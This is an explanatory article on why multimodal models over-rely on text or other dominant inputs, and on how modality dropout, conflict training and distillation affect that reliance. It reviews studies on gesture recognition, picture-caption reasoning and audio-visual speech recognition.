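# Modality dropout and gradient balancing as remedies for text over-reliance in multimodal models

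## Why models lean on text, and how the leaning is measured

Multimodal models are machine-learning systems that take in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text together with images, audio or video. Some classify a photograph together with its caption, and others recognise speech from both the audio and video of the speaker's lips. A multimodal language model receives images, audio or video as tokens (the small units in which it also receives words) and answers in text.

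Multimodal models often follow the text even when another input holds the evidence for the right answer, a failure called text over-reliance. For example, a model shown a photograph of a banana recoloured purple may answer "yellow" when asked the banana's colour. Two families of training method aim to correct this. Modality dropout hides a whole modality at random on some training examples. Gradient modulation rescales or redirects the training signal that reaches each modality's part of the network. Both assume that, during training, one input can keep a model from learning to use another. A very small model is enough to show how this happens.

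### How one input starves another

Take a classifier that decides whether a captioned photograph shows a dog. It has two encoders: one turns the caption into a list of numbers (features), the other does the same for the photograph. Fusion is the step that combines the two lists. In the simplest design one layer of weights reads both lists, which amounts to giving each modality its own score and adding the scores:

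z = z_text + z_image, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The scores are logits, and p is the probability the model gives to "dog". A total logit of 0 means p = 0.5, and larger logits push p towards 1.

Training needs a number for how wrong the model is. The usual one, the cross-entropy loss, equals −ln p when the photograph does show a dog. It is near 0 for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient is the set of slopes of this loss, one for each adjustable weight, and every training step moves each weight a little way downhill. For a weight w in the image encoder the slope is

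(p − 1) × ∂z_image/∂w

The first factor is the error, which both encoders share. It shrinks as the combined answer improves, no matter which input improved it. The second factor is how strongly w affects the image logit.

At the start both logits are near 0, so p is 0.5 and the error has size 0.5. Captions that contain the word "dog" are easy to learn from, so the text logit climbs quickly. Suppose it reaches 3 while the image logit has only reached 0.2. The sum is 3.2, p is 0.961, and the error is 0.039. The image encoder has learned almost nothing, but its training signal has fallen to about a thirteenth of its initial size.

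The text encoder receives the same error of 0.039, so the arithmetic does not itself favour text, but the text encoder has already learned. The error is much larger when a caption misleads. If the text logit is −3, then p is 0.057 and the error is 0.943. The image encoder therefore gets most of its useful training signal from examples where the caption fails, and it gets little from a training set with few such examples.

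Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, produced what looks like the same effect in a large network. They fine-tuned (trained further) OpenVLA, a robot-control model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In one run they painted a coloured square into a corner of every training image, with one colour for each of ten tasks, so that the image alone identified the task. A control run had no squares. They then made the instruction unreadable. The model trained with squares completed the task matching the square in 7 to 8% of episodes, against 3 to 6% for the control, so it had barely learned the cue even though the cue identified the task in every training image. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the language pathway, which was already trained in the base model and fit the data without the cue.

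A trained model's output depends most on its dominant modality, which is whichever input best predicts the training target. In robot control, that can be vision. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT on simulated tasks. In one group of tasks, ten goals share the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. When they swapped in the instruction for a different goal, the model carried it out in 97% of episodes. In another group, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the camera view is enough to identify the task. There the model carried out the swapped instruction in at most 1% of episodes and almost always completed the task that matched the layout. On that same group, a second model, π0.5, did the new task in 28% of episodes, the old one in 30% and neither in 42%, so the training recipe evidently matters too.

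### Causes specific to multimodal language models

Text usually has a head start in multimodal language models. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes, citing earlier work, that the core language model has typically trained on trillions of text tokens, while the image encoder has trained on a comparatively small collection. In the dog classifier, this corresponds to a text logit near 3 before joint training begins.

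Wu and colleagues add a second cause, redundant tokens. These models produce each output token by spreading a fixed budget of attention (weights that sum to one) over the input tokens. A picture can fill thousands of tokens, many of them close to duplicates, while the question fills a hundred. To measure the imbalance they define a Modality Dominance Index:

MDI = (A_T / |T|) / (A_O / |O|)

Here A_T and A_O are the total attention on text tokens and on other tokens, and |T| and |O| are the numbers of each. When the index is above 1, the average text token receives more attention than the average non-text token. Repeating the same non-text tokens ten times, which added length but no content, raised the index in the last layers from 1.16 to 8.70 for an audio model, from 3.52 to 16.25 for a time-series model and from 0.20 to 1.35 for a model that reads graphs (networks of linked items).

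This is weaker evidence than it looks. If |O| grows tenfold and the split of total attention stays the same, the index rises tenfold by definition. The measured rises were about 7.5-fold, 4.6-fold and 6.8-fold, so each copy got less attention, but the repeated input as a whole gained attention relative to the text.

A third proposal concerns the geometry of attention. The weight on an input token depends on how well its key (a vector computed from that token) matches a query (a vector computed from the token that the model is processing). In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared image keys with text keys in three models using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is near zero for two samples from the same distribution. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 between image and text keys, but never exceeded 0.09 between two subsets of the same modality. They hypothesise that queries,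 which language pretraining has mostly shaped, match text keys better. The separation is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't establish it, since two clusters of keys can lie far apart and still match a query equally well. Their fine-tuning method, which pulls the two clusters together, equalled or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all 42 pairings of model and benchmark. This is encouraging, but better benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about text bias.

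### Reliance and over-reliance

Models are often right to rely on text. The question and answer options are text, and a caption may state clearly what is hard to see in a photograph. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how large this legitimate reliance can be. Working inside seven multimodal language models, the researchers replaced each token's internal vector with the nearest of 256 standard vectors, which erases fine detail. Accuracy on six visual tasks fell by 25.9 points when they did this to the text and by 6.5 when they did it to the image. But the text included the question, instructions and options, and even a model that used the image perfectly would fail without those. The researchers therefore describe the difference as relative dependence.

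To call reliance excessive one needs a standard for the right amount. Psychologists who study perception have one in the ideal observer, which weights each cue by its reliability. If the errors of two cues are independent, with variances σ_t² for text and σ_v² for vision, the best weight on vision is

(1/σ_v²) / (1/σ_t² + 1/σ_v²)

A cue whose errors have four times the variance deserves a quarter of the other's weight.

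Xie and Alanwar applied this standard to six vision-language models. Each model had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line from a picture and a sentence that gave the position as an interval. The picture could be blurred and noisy, and the interval could be wide or narrow. The two sources disagreed slightly, so the answer showed how much weight the model gave each one. All six models gave the picture more weight when it deserved more, but they adjusted between 11 and 82% as much as the ideal observer. Between 39 and 78% of answers copied the midpoint of the stated interval. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because it is measured against what each model could itself make out from the picture. Models can also rely too much on the picture. When given a clean picture and an exact sentence, one model put 0.70 of its weight on the picture.

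Few studies can compute an ideal weight. Most use one of four rougher measures: missing-input tests, question-only accuracy, conflict tests, and attention or attribution shares.

### Taking an input away

A missing-input test removes one modality at test time and records accuracy. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 14 models that accept text, vision and audio, using 273 multiple-choice items that human annotators had checked. They replaced the picture with blank frames, replaced the sound with silence, or masked all text except the question and options. Removing text lowered accuracy more than removing vision did in 11 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model on intact inputs at 84.2%, scored 71.0% without vision and 63.2% without text.

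The difference between two such scores is the missing-input gap, here 7.8 points. A smaller gap can be misleading, though researchers often treat it as a sign of better balance. Suppose a classifier scores 80% with the image removed and 50% with the text removed, a gap of 30 points. After some corrective training, the scores are 65% and 50%. The gap has halved only because the classifier has become worse at using text, and it is no better at using images. A smaller gap is a good sign only if accuracy without the text has risen, and even then researchers need to check accuracy with all inputs present.

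Removing an input also changes the task. Blank frames may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop in performance may come from their unfamiliarity. Kang and colleagues found that in all 14 models, damaging vision or audio hurt more than removing it, by an average of 1.9 points for vision and 2.7 for audio. For text, removal hurt more than damage, by 4.3 points.

Question-only accuracy is a special case in which the model gets the question and any answer options but no picture or sound. It estimates the language prior, which is what the model can guess from words alone. The 14 models scored 28 to 38% on this test, where chance was 25% because each question had four options. When Kang and colleagues supplied the full text channel, still without picture or sound, the models scored 34 to 48%, with an average of 41%. With all inputs, the same models scored 64 to 84%.

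So text alone raised scores about 16 points above guessing. That figure depends on the test items as much as on the models, and a model that can guess an answer without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had the highest text-only score, 47.8%, and gained about 21 points from the full input. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8% on text alone and gained 43 points. The models scored 18 to 29% in the reverse test, with only picture and sound, but this result is even harder to interpret because Kang and colleagues had replaced the question with a generic instruction.

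### Making inputs disagree

A conflict test keeps every input but makes the text contradict another one, as when a speaker's words and tone of voice express opposite feelings. The researcher records which input the model's answer follows, sometimes as a text preference ratio, which measures how often the answer follows the text.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) is the most controlled recent version. Each item begins with a video, a sound and a written passage that all present the same thing, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar. The model must recognise the thing and then recall a fact about it, and one of the five answer options is to abstain. Al Nazi and colleagues then replaced every combination of the three inputs, from none to all three, with material about something else. The 255 questions, eight combinations and two sets of media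 (one real, one synthetic) produced 4,080 test items.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the ten models tested averaged 90.0% accuracy on the synthetic set when the passage, video and sound were all intact. Replacing only the passage lowered mean accuracy by 19.5 points, even though the video and sound still agreed on the right answer. Replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1 points, and replacing only the sound lowered it by 0.7.

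The usual objection to such comparisons is that the inputs carry unequal information, and Al Nazi and colleagues partly addressed it. On the real set, human annotators recognised the thing from video alone 94.5% of the time, from text alone 94.4% and from sound alone 93.1%, so the inputs were about equally clear to people. They may not have been equally clear to the models, and if a model processes sound poorly, giving it less weight is reasonable. Al Nazi and colleagues also caution that the text passages are narratives and may carry more cues than the other inputs.

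Other conflict tests give milder or even opposite results. Kang and colleagues swapped mismatched material into one input at a time and found that the answer followed text 67% of the time, vision 81% and audio 82%. Their items come from benchmarks of social reasoning and audiovisual events, where the text is less likely to describe the answer fully on its own. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making bananas purple, for example, and the six models they tested reported the colour shown in 64 to 79% of the undegraded photographs. Naming the object in the question lowered the probability of that colour by only 4 to 9 percentage points. A conflict test therefore measures a preference between two particular pieces of evidence, and the result may not hold for other kinds of text.

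### Dividing up the credit

Attribution methods assign each input a share of the model's performance. Al Nazi and colleagues used Shapley values, which come from game theory. All three inputs are first replaced, then restored one at a time, and the change in accuracy is recorded after each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change from restoring it, taken over all possible orders. For mean accuracy across the ten models on the synthetic set, the values are 26.9 points for text, 14.7 for video and −4.2 for audio. Text had the largest value in all ten models, and audio had a negative value in seven.

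The negative figure for audio should be read with caution because it comes entirely from one comparison, in which the task itself changes. When all three inputs are wrong, the correct response is nearly always to abstain, and the models did so 52.6% of the time. When the sound alone is restored, the correct response is usually the factual answer, which the models gave only 36.4% of the time. In the other three combinations, restoring the sound raised mean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.3 points.

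Attention shares are easier to obtain, because anyone can read the attention weights from an open model, but they are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues measured them in ten model-benchmark pairs across five non-text modalities. The table shows figures from the last two layers of one model for each modality.

| Model | Other input | Text tokens | Other tokens | MDI | Share of attention on the other input |
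|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | images | 119 | 3,584 | 33.1 | 54% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | video | 15 | 2,338 | 157.5 | 51% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | audio | 71 | 80 | 1.2 | 49% |
| ChatTS-14B | time series | 67 | 33 | 3.5 | 8% |
| GraphGPT-7B | graphs | 597 | 25 | 0.2 | 14% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that text dominates everywhere except in graphs, which is true per token. But which model counts as text-dominated depends on whether one divides by the number of tokens. In the last column, which omits that division, video still receives half of the attention in the video model, the one with the most extreme index, while text receives 86% in the graph model, their exception.

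Neither version measures what the model would do without the input. Wu and colleagues sorted exam-style questions by how heavily LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention favored text. Removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10% in the fifth of questions where attention favored text most, and raised it from 15% to 20% in the fifth where attention favored text least. They interpret this as the model neglecting images on the questions where images matter. But the 20-point drop shows that the model was using the images on those questions, even though its attention favored text.

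Wu and colleagues also deleted 90% of the image tokens from the same model. Deleting tokens at random lowered the index from 15.6 to 3.5 and accuracy from 33.2% to 30.3%. When they kept the most informative tokens instead, the index also fell to 3.5, but accuracy was 33.7%. They warn that the index describes where attention goes and does not measure an input's causal importance.

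## Hiding whole inputs at random: gesture recognition and picture-caption reasoning

In the dog classifier, the image encoder stops learning because a good caption keeps the shared error small. Modality dropout removes the caption from some training examples, so the model has to predict the label from the photograph alone.

### The method step by step

For each training example, the program draws a mask with one random bit per modality, where 1 means keep and 0 means hide. It replaces each hidden modality with a placeholder, leaves the label unchanged and takes an ordinary training step. Because it draws a new mask each time an example comes up, the network trains on the same photograph sometimes with its caption and sometimes without. At test time, the program keeps every modality.

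Training therefore minimises an average over masks as well as over examples. For a captioned photograph, with ℓ for the loss and ∅ for a hidden input, the expected loss is

P(both) × ℓ(text, image) + P(image only) × ℓ(∅, image) + P(text only) × ℓ(text, ∅)

With more modalities there is one term for each subset of inputs:

L = Σ_m P(m) × ℓ(x_m, y)

Here m runs over the masks, x_m is the example after masking and y is its label. M modalities have 2^M − 1 non-empty subsets, so most implementations sample one mask at a time. Gu, Saito and Ma (2025), in *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout*, instead computed every term at every step. This was practical because their disease classifier had a small fusion network and only two inputs, a CT scan and a table of patient data.

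Now return to the moment when the text logit is 3 and the image logit 0.2. With both inputs present, the error is 0.039. With the caption hidden, the text logit disappears from the sum, which leaves z = 0.2, p = 0.55 and an error of 0.45. If the program hides the caption on a quarter of examples, the image encoder's average error is

0.75 × 0.039 + 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 0.14

This is more than three times its value without dropout. Hiding the photograph on another quarter of the examples lowers the average slightly, to 0.13, because the image encoder learns nothing from an example without an image. The choice of input to hide matters, and in audio-visual speech recognition dropout can even increase dependence on the audio.

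### What replaces the hidden input

The stand-in for a hidden input should carry no evidence about the answer, and zeros do not guarantee that. An encoder may turn an all-zero image into features that the rest of the network treats as meaningful. This happened in *Malformer* (2026), a malware detector with image, text, graph and audio inputs, where an image of all zeros or all ones heavily skewed the predictions. Replacing the image encoder's output with zeros, as dropout had done during training, let the later layers ignore the missing image.

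A common alternative is a learned placeholder, a vector that training adjusts like any other weight. In *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026), each modality contributes the features

h = M × encoder(x) + (1 − M) × t

where M is 1 if the modality is present and 0 if it is missing, and t is that modality's placeholder. During pretraining the program hides each modality with probability 0.15.

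*Context-driven Missing-Modality Learning for Robust Medical Diagnosis with Image-Tabular Data* (2026) argues that one fixed placeholder vector ignores differences between patients, so it computes the placeholder from the inputs that remain. It also adds a signal that marks each input as present or missing. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025) takes a simpler approach, replacing hidden text with an empty string and a hidden image with zeros.

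Gu and colleagues compared zeros with learned placeholders, and random masks with their all-subsets loss. With both inputs present, the four combinations scored within 0.011 of one another in AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on each of three diagnostic tasks. The differences were larger when the classifier had only the scan. In predicting cancer within a year, random masks with zeros scored 0.707, while the other three combinations scored 0.738 to 0.751. But Gu and colleagues kept the encoders frozen, so training could improve how the features were fused but could not improve an undertrained encoder.

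### ModDrop and missing sensors

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *ModDrop* for gesture recognition, with no text among the inputs. They extended ordinary dropout, which switches off individual units of a network at random, to whole input channels. They wanted to stop the network from learning false dependencies between channels and keep it working when a sensor fails.

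Neverova and colleagues used a dataset of 13,858 Italian conversational gestures, recorded with a depth camera, and their network had to recognise 20 kinds. The network received video of each hand and the tracked positions of the body's joints. The researchers added sound from an earlier release of the data, in which the performers speak a word or phrase with the same meaning as the gesture.

The researchers trained the network in stages. Four pathways (left hand, right hand, body joints and audio) first learned to classify gestures separately. The researchers then initialized the shared layers to average the pathways' predictions, with every connection between modalities set to zero. Finally, they let those connections change and trained the whole network with dropout, setting each channel to zero with probability 10%. If the draws are independent, all four channels are present in 66% of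 examples and only one is present in fewer than 0.4%.

| Channel missing at test time | Accuracy without ModDrop (%) | Accuracy with ModDrop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.77 | 96.81 |
| Left hand | 89.09 | 91.87 |
| Right hand | 81.25 | 85.36 |
| Both hands | 53.13 | 73.28 |
| Body joints | 38.41 | 92.82 |
| Audio | 84.10 | 92.59 |

Training with ModDrop shrank the gap between accuracy without audio and accuracy without body joints from 45.7 points to 0.2. Both accuracies rose, which is the desirable way to close the gap. The trained model reached 92.82% accuracy from the hands and audio alone, so those inputs already contained most of the evidence needed to recognize the gestures.

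The fall to 38.41% may overstate how much the network without ModDrop depended on the body joints, because its training never included an all-zero channel. When Neverova and colleagues applied 50% noise to that channel instead of removing it, the same network still scored 93.31%. The comparison isn't decisive, since noise leaves part of the signal intact.

With complete inputs, ModDrop raised accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. Training the pathways separately had raised it much more, from 93.33% to 96.31%. Separate training addresses the same problem as dropout does in the dog classifier, because each encoder learns before it is trained on an error shared with the others. By the time ModDrop began, there was probably little left to improve in the encoders.

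Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Vision-language Prompting and Modality Dropout*, also found a small effect on complete inputs, this time in a system that recognises emotions from text as well as speech, face images and video. Its test score was 89.52 without modality dropout, 89.87 at a rate of 15%, 90.15 at 30% and 89.08 at 50%. The largest gain equals about seven of the 1,169 test clips, and the cross-validation score fell steadily over the same range of rates, from 84.25 to 82.34. Qi and colleagues conclude that dropout relieves dependence between modalities, but they did not test the system with missing or conflicting inputs, so a higher score could have come from ordinary regularisation.

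### TRAVLR and the pull of the caption

In *TRAVLR*, Chow, Tan and Kan (2021) tested directly whether the method reduces text bias. Each example shows coloured shapes on a six-by-six grid, both as a picture and as a caption listing every shape and its coordinates. The model must judge whether a statement about the scene is true. The statements concern relative position, the number of shapes of one kind, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", or which of two kinds is more common. The picture and caption contain the same facts, so the model can answer correctly from either one.

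The researchers used four vision-language models already trained on images paired with text: VisualBERT, UNITER, LXMERT and ALBEF. The score is the average of the F1 scores for true and false statements. Guessing scores about 50, and giving the same answer every time scores about 33. The test scenes contain combinations, such as particular pairs of positions or numbers, that the researchers kept out of the training set.

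When trained on pictures and captions together without dropout, the models scored between 34 and 51 on the picture alone, which is chance or worse. Chow and colleagues then trained them on a mixture in which 50% of examples had both inputs, 25% only the picture and 25% only the caption.

| Task | Model | Picture alone, no dropout | Picture alone, dropout | Caption alone, dropout | Both, dropout |
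|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | VisualBERT | 49.3 | 50.6 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| | UNITER | 50.2 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| | LXMERT | 33.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| | ALBEF | 48.6 | 48.3 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Counting | VisualBERT | 45.2 | 65.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| | UNITER | 42.4 | 66.0 | 97.9 | 97.4 |
| | LXMERT | 50.7 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 54.4 |
| | ALBEF | 43.2 | 47.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Quantifiers | VisualBERT | 49.5 | 66.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
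| | UNITER | 48.1 | 75.0 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| | LXMERT | 49.0 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 50.1 |
| | ALBEF | 47.7 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Comparison | VisualBERT | 51.1 | 59.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| | UNITER | 46.8 | 61.8 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| | LXMERT | 50.7 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 56.6 |
| | ALBEF | 47.2 | 42.8 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

Dropout did teach some of the models to make some use of the picture. On every task except position, VisualBERT, UNITER and LXMERT scored 8 to 27 points higher when given only the picture. ALBEF stayed near or below chance throughout. But in nearly every row, models scored almost the same with both inputs as with the caption alone.

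In most rows this is not a fault, since the caption describes the scene perfectly. The five rows where the picture alone beat the caption alone are more informative, because the picture was the better source there. In all five, the score with both inputs stayed close to the caption-only score or fell below it. LXMERT, for example, scored 64.7 on quantifiers with the picture alone and 50.1 with the caption added.

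Chow and colleagues name UNITER on the position task as an exception to the general text bias, because it seemed to have overfitted to the picture. It scored 64.2 with the picture alone and 50.0 with the caption alone, but 49.7 with both, so adding the caption removed the picture's whole advantage. These scores come from a single training run, the only one of three that converged.

The models' greater reliance on the caption makes sense given their training. On test scenes drawn from the same distribution as the training scenes, the caption was the better source in four of those five rows. The picture became the better source only on the unfamiliar combinations, where the models still relied on the caption.

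The paper's main text reports no significant reduction in text bias, but its appendix concludes that dropout eased the bias "to some extent". Both conclusions fit the results, depending on whether one looks at the picture-only scores or the scores with both inputs.

Unlike in the gesture experiments, dropout also lowered performance here when both inputs were present. Scores fell in 15 of the 16 rows, though by more than five points in only five of them. The largest loss was 21.5 points, for UNITER on position.

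*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) suggests comparing a model that has lost an input with a specialist trained only on the remaining input, which is a stricter standard. On TRAVLR's quantifier task, models trained only on pictures scored 86.6 (VisualBERT), 95.1 (UNITER) and 96.7 (LXMERT), about 20 to 32 points above the same models trained with dropout. However, the specialists had seen four times as many picture-only examples. When the number was equal, mixing in captions helped picture reasoning on quantifiers, where the dropout models scored 9 to 31 points higher than the specialists, but hurt it on position, where UNITER scored 27 points lower and LXMERT 66 points lower.

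### Robustness and weighting are different skills

The dog classifier shows how a model can pass a missing-input test and still give text too much weight. Suppose that after successful training with dropout, a caption that mentions a dog gives a logit of 3 and a photograph of a dog gives 2. With the caption removed, p is 0.88 and the classifier correctly answers "dog". When the same caption accompanies a photograph of a cat, which gives −2, the logits sum to 1, p is 0.73, and the classifier still answers "dog".

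Dropout has trained each score to be right on its own. But if captions and photographs agree in the training data, no term of the expected loss penalises the wrong choice when they disagree. Instead of just adding scores, a large network can learn to use the picture only when the caption is missing. This would satisfy every term of the loss, yet the network would ignore the picture whenever a caption is present. TRAVLR's results closely resemble this pattern.

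A hidden caption is also a weaker lesson than a misleading one. The misleading caption with a logit of −3 gave the image encoder an error of 0.943, and hiding it lowers the error to 0.45. Neverova and colleagues' analysis of a one-layer network leads to the same conclusion. Let q be the probability of hiding each input, and x the feature that an image weight multiplies. In the dog classifier's notation, the average slope for that weight under dropout is approximately

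(1 − q) × (slope without dropout) − q(1 − q) × σ′ × x × z_text

where σ′ is a positive factor, largest when the model is unsure. Training moves weights against the slope, so the second part pushes the image score towards the sign of the text score. Neverova and colleagues describe this as aligning correlated modalities. That strengthens the image encoder's training when the caption is right, and weakens it when the caption is wrong.

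Few tests from 2025 and 2026 address this weakness in text-and-image models. Most recent work on modality dropout, including that of Gu and colleagues, addresses missing data and so measures accuracy with an input absent. The clearest comparison between dropout and training on conflicting inputs uses sound and pictures. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) studied a language model that answers questions about the sound of a video clip, such as whether a cello can be heard. They took pairs of clips with different answers, combined each picture with each soundtrack, and labelled all four combinations by the sound. As a control, they kept the same labelling rule but replaced the conflicting combinations with modality dropout.

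Their Shortcut Index is the picture's share of the total effect that swapping pictures and sounds has on the answer. For a question about sound, it should be 0. It was 0.56 before this training, about 0.40 after training with dropout and 0.21 after training with conflicts, so dropout reduced it by a little under half as much as conflict training did. On clips where picture and sound disagreed, the dropout model followed the sound 17.6 percentage points less often than the conflict-trained one. The over-used input here was the picture, so the experiment is about how models weight their inputs in general and applies only indirectly to text.

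Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MoGround*, did measure the effect of text. They took questions that a model could answer correctly from the picture, added a caption irrelevant to the answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong option. They then fine-tuned seven vision-language models on picture questions with the caption either dropped or replaced with a misleading one. The training data also included text questions that kept both inputs.

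On new questions of the same kind, the average rate of switching fell from 7.6% to 3.7%. It fell from 27.4% to 13.6% on a harder set, with captions that a person had written to steer the model towards a wrong option, and from 2.6% to 1.9% on questions from established benchmarks. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by an average of only 0.1 points. The training reduced text over-reliance, but the reduction can't all be attributed to dropping captions, because the same training also included captions that contradicted the picture.

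## When dropout strengthens the dominant input: audio-visual speech recognition

An audio-visual speech recogniser transcribes what someone says from the sound and from video of the lips. Sound is rightly the dominant modality, because many speech sounds look nearly identical on the lips. Video helps mainly in noise, which does not affect the picture. The usual score is the word error rate, the number of words the recogniser substitutes, omits or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. For Mandarin, researchers count characters instead.

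In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) tested six recent recognisers on clean speech. Removing the video barely changed the word error rate, while removing the sound raised it ten- to a hundredfold in most of them. They also used Shapley values to measure each input's influence on the predicted words, whether or not those words were right. In clean speech, sound accounted for 63 to 73% of that influence in most of the models. When the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, the share was still about 40 to 46%, and one model, Auto-AVSR, stayed near 57% at every noise level. Cappellazzo and colleagues call this a persistent audio bias. That is plausible, but they had no ideal share to compare these figures with, so it is hard to say how much of the reliance is excessive.

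*Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (2026) found that almost all the models it tested did better with sound alone than with sound and video on new clips matched to LRS3, a standard collection of TED talks.

Video is also often missing in practice, because speakers turn away, leave the frame or switch off the camera. Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023) propose in *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* that extra video, in training or at test time, should never make a recogniser worse. An eight-layer LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) failed this standard. On noisy speech without video, its word error rate was 46.38% after training on sound alone and 51.53% after training on sound and video. Hiding the video at random during training lowered the latter error rate to 48.13%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Conformers,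 the newer architecture behind most leading recognisers, met the standard when trained with dropout.

### The cost when the video is intact

*A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined how dropout affects accuracy when no input is missing. It used MISP2021 and MISP2022, two datasets of Mandarin conversation recorded in homes with several people talking at once. The test audio came from distant microphones, and speakers overlapped in about half of it.

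They trained five recognisers with video dropout rates from 0 to 70%, then tested each with anywhere from none to all of the video missing. Higher dropout lowered the error rate when most or all of the video was missing but raised it when the video was complete or nearly complete.

A second set of recognisers differed in how many of their training clips lost frames. The table gives their character error rates in per cent, averaged over three patterns of loss (a continuous stretch, whole clips, and frames at regular intervals).

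| Training | 0% of video missing | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Sound and complete video | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
| Frames hidden in half the clips | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |
| Frames hidden in every clip | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Half the clips, starting from the complete-video model | 21.53 | 22.47 | 23.65 | 24.55 | 25.90 |
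| The same, with distillation | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 25.45 |

Without dropout, adding lip video to sound lowers the error rate by 3.99 points when the input is complete. Hiding video frames in every training clip reduces that gain by 2.12 points, more than half, while hiding them in half the clips reduces it by 0.58. Both recognisers trained with dropout make fewer errors than the one trained without it once a quarter or more of the video is missing. When all the video is missing, both still make more errors than the sound-only recogniser.

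The table also shows that more dropout does not always make a recogniser more robust. In every column, including the last, the recogniser trained with frames missing from every clip did worse than the one trained with frames missing from half the clips. Keeping some complete clips in the training data evidently helps even when the test has no video.

### Three signs of an audio-only recogniser

Dai and colleagues attribute the loss to dropout-induced modality bias, in which training with hidden video makes the recogniser depend even more on sound. They support this by comparing their models with a recogniser trained on sound alone.

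They first looked at the error curves. A sound-only recogniser has a flat curve because missing video cannot affect it, and the audio-visual curves moved towards that flat line as dropout increased. In the table, losing all the video raises the error by 5.5 points without dropout, 3.9 with frames hidden in half the clips and 2.7 with frames hidden in all of them. A flat curve is ambiguous because a robust recogniser should also have one, but these curves are worrying because they flattened partly through an increase in errors on complete video.

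The researchers then scored each audio-visual recogniser's transcripts against the sound-only recogniser's output instead of the correct text. Agreement rose with the dropout rate. This is more specific evidence than the curves, because two recognisers can have the same error rate but make different mistakes.

Finally, they fed complete clips to the recognisers and compared the features inside the encoders using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For the same clip, the features came closer to those of the sound-only recogniser as dropout increased. Nothing was missing from these clips, so sensible adaptation to absent video can't explain the result. But the audio-visual recognisers had started from the weights of a trained sound-only one, so dropout may have kept them near their starting point rather than pulled them back to it. Either way,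 they would be making less use of the lips.

The drift was far from complete. Dai and colleagues also tested the models with a babble of voices that was not in the training data. At the highest noise level, the error rate was 75.76% for the sound-only recogniser and 63.80% for the one trained with frames hidden in every clip, so the latter was presumably still getting a good deal of information from the lips. Their final system reached 55.65%. They also observed that the bias is weaker on cleaner collections such as LRS2 and LRS3, where dropout works more like ordinary data augmentation.

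### Holding the model to its earlier behaviour

The proposed fix keeps the dropout and adds distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Dai and colleagues first train the teacher on complete clips and freeze it. The student starts as a copy. For each training clip the teacher receives all the video while the student receives it with frames hidden, and the student's loss is

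L = 0.1 × L_distillation + 0.9 × L_recognition

The distillation term measures how far the student's internal features are from the teacher's. Because the teacher's features also reflect the lips, the student can't keep this distance small by relying on the sound alone. It has to use the sound and the remaining frames to infer what the hidden frames would have contributed.

Training with distillation removed the trade-off on complete video, with an error rate of 21.11% compared with the teacher's 21.14%. The error rate was also 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than with the same training without distillation at every level of missing video.

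With no video, the student still did slightly worse than the sound-only recogniser. The researchers therefore trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the audio branch, which the system switches on when the video is entirely missing. This lowered the error rate from 25.45% to 24.94%, just below the sound-only recogniser's 25.13%. Training with extra augmented audio lowered a small adapter's error rate from 25.35% to 25.08%.

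### Why the choice of input matters

The dog classifier shows how this happens. At the point in training where the text logit is 3 and the image logit is 0.2, the shared error is 0.039. If the photograph is then hidden on half of the examples, the image encoder learns nothing from those, so its average error halves to about 0.020. The text encoder has to classify them alone, so its average error rises slightly, to 0.043. Dropout therefore gives more training to the text encoder, which was already ahead, and less to the image encoder.

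Hiding the caption instead, on half of the examples, raises the image encoder's average error to 0.245. The dropout rate is the same, but this weaker encoder's training signal is about twelve times larger. In speech recognition, sound is the dominant input, like the caption, and lip video is the weaker one, like the photograph, so hiding the video trains the recogniser to do without it.

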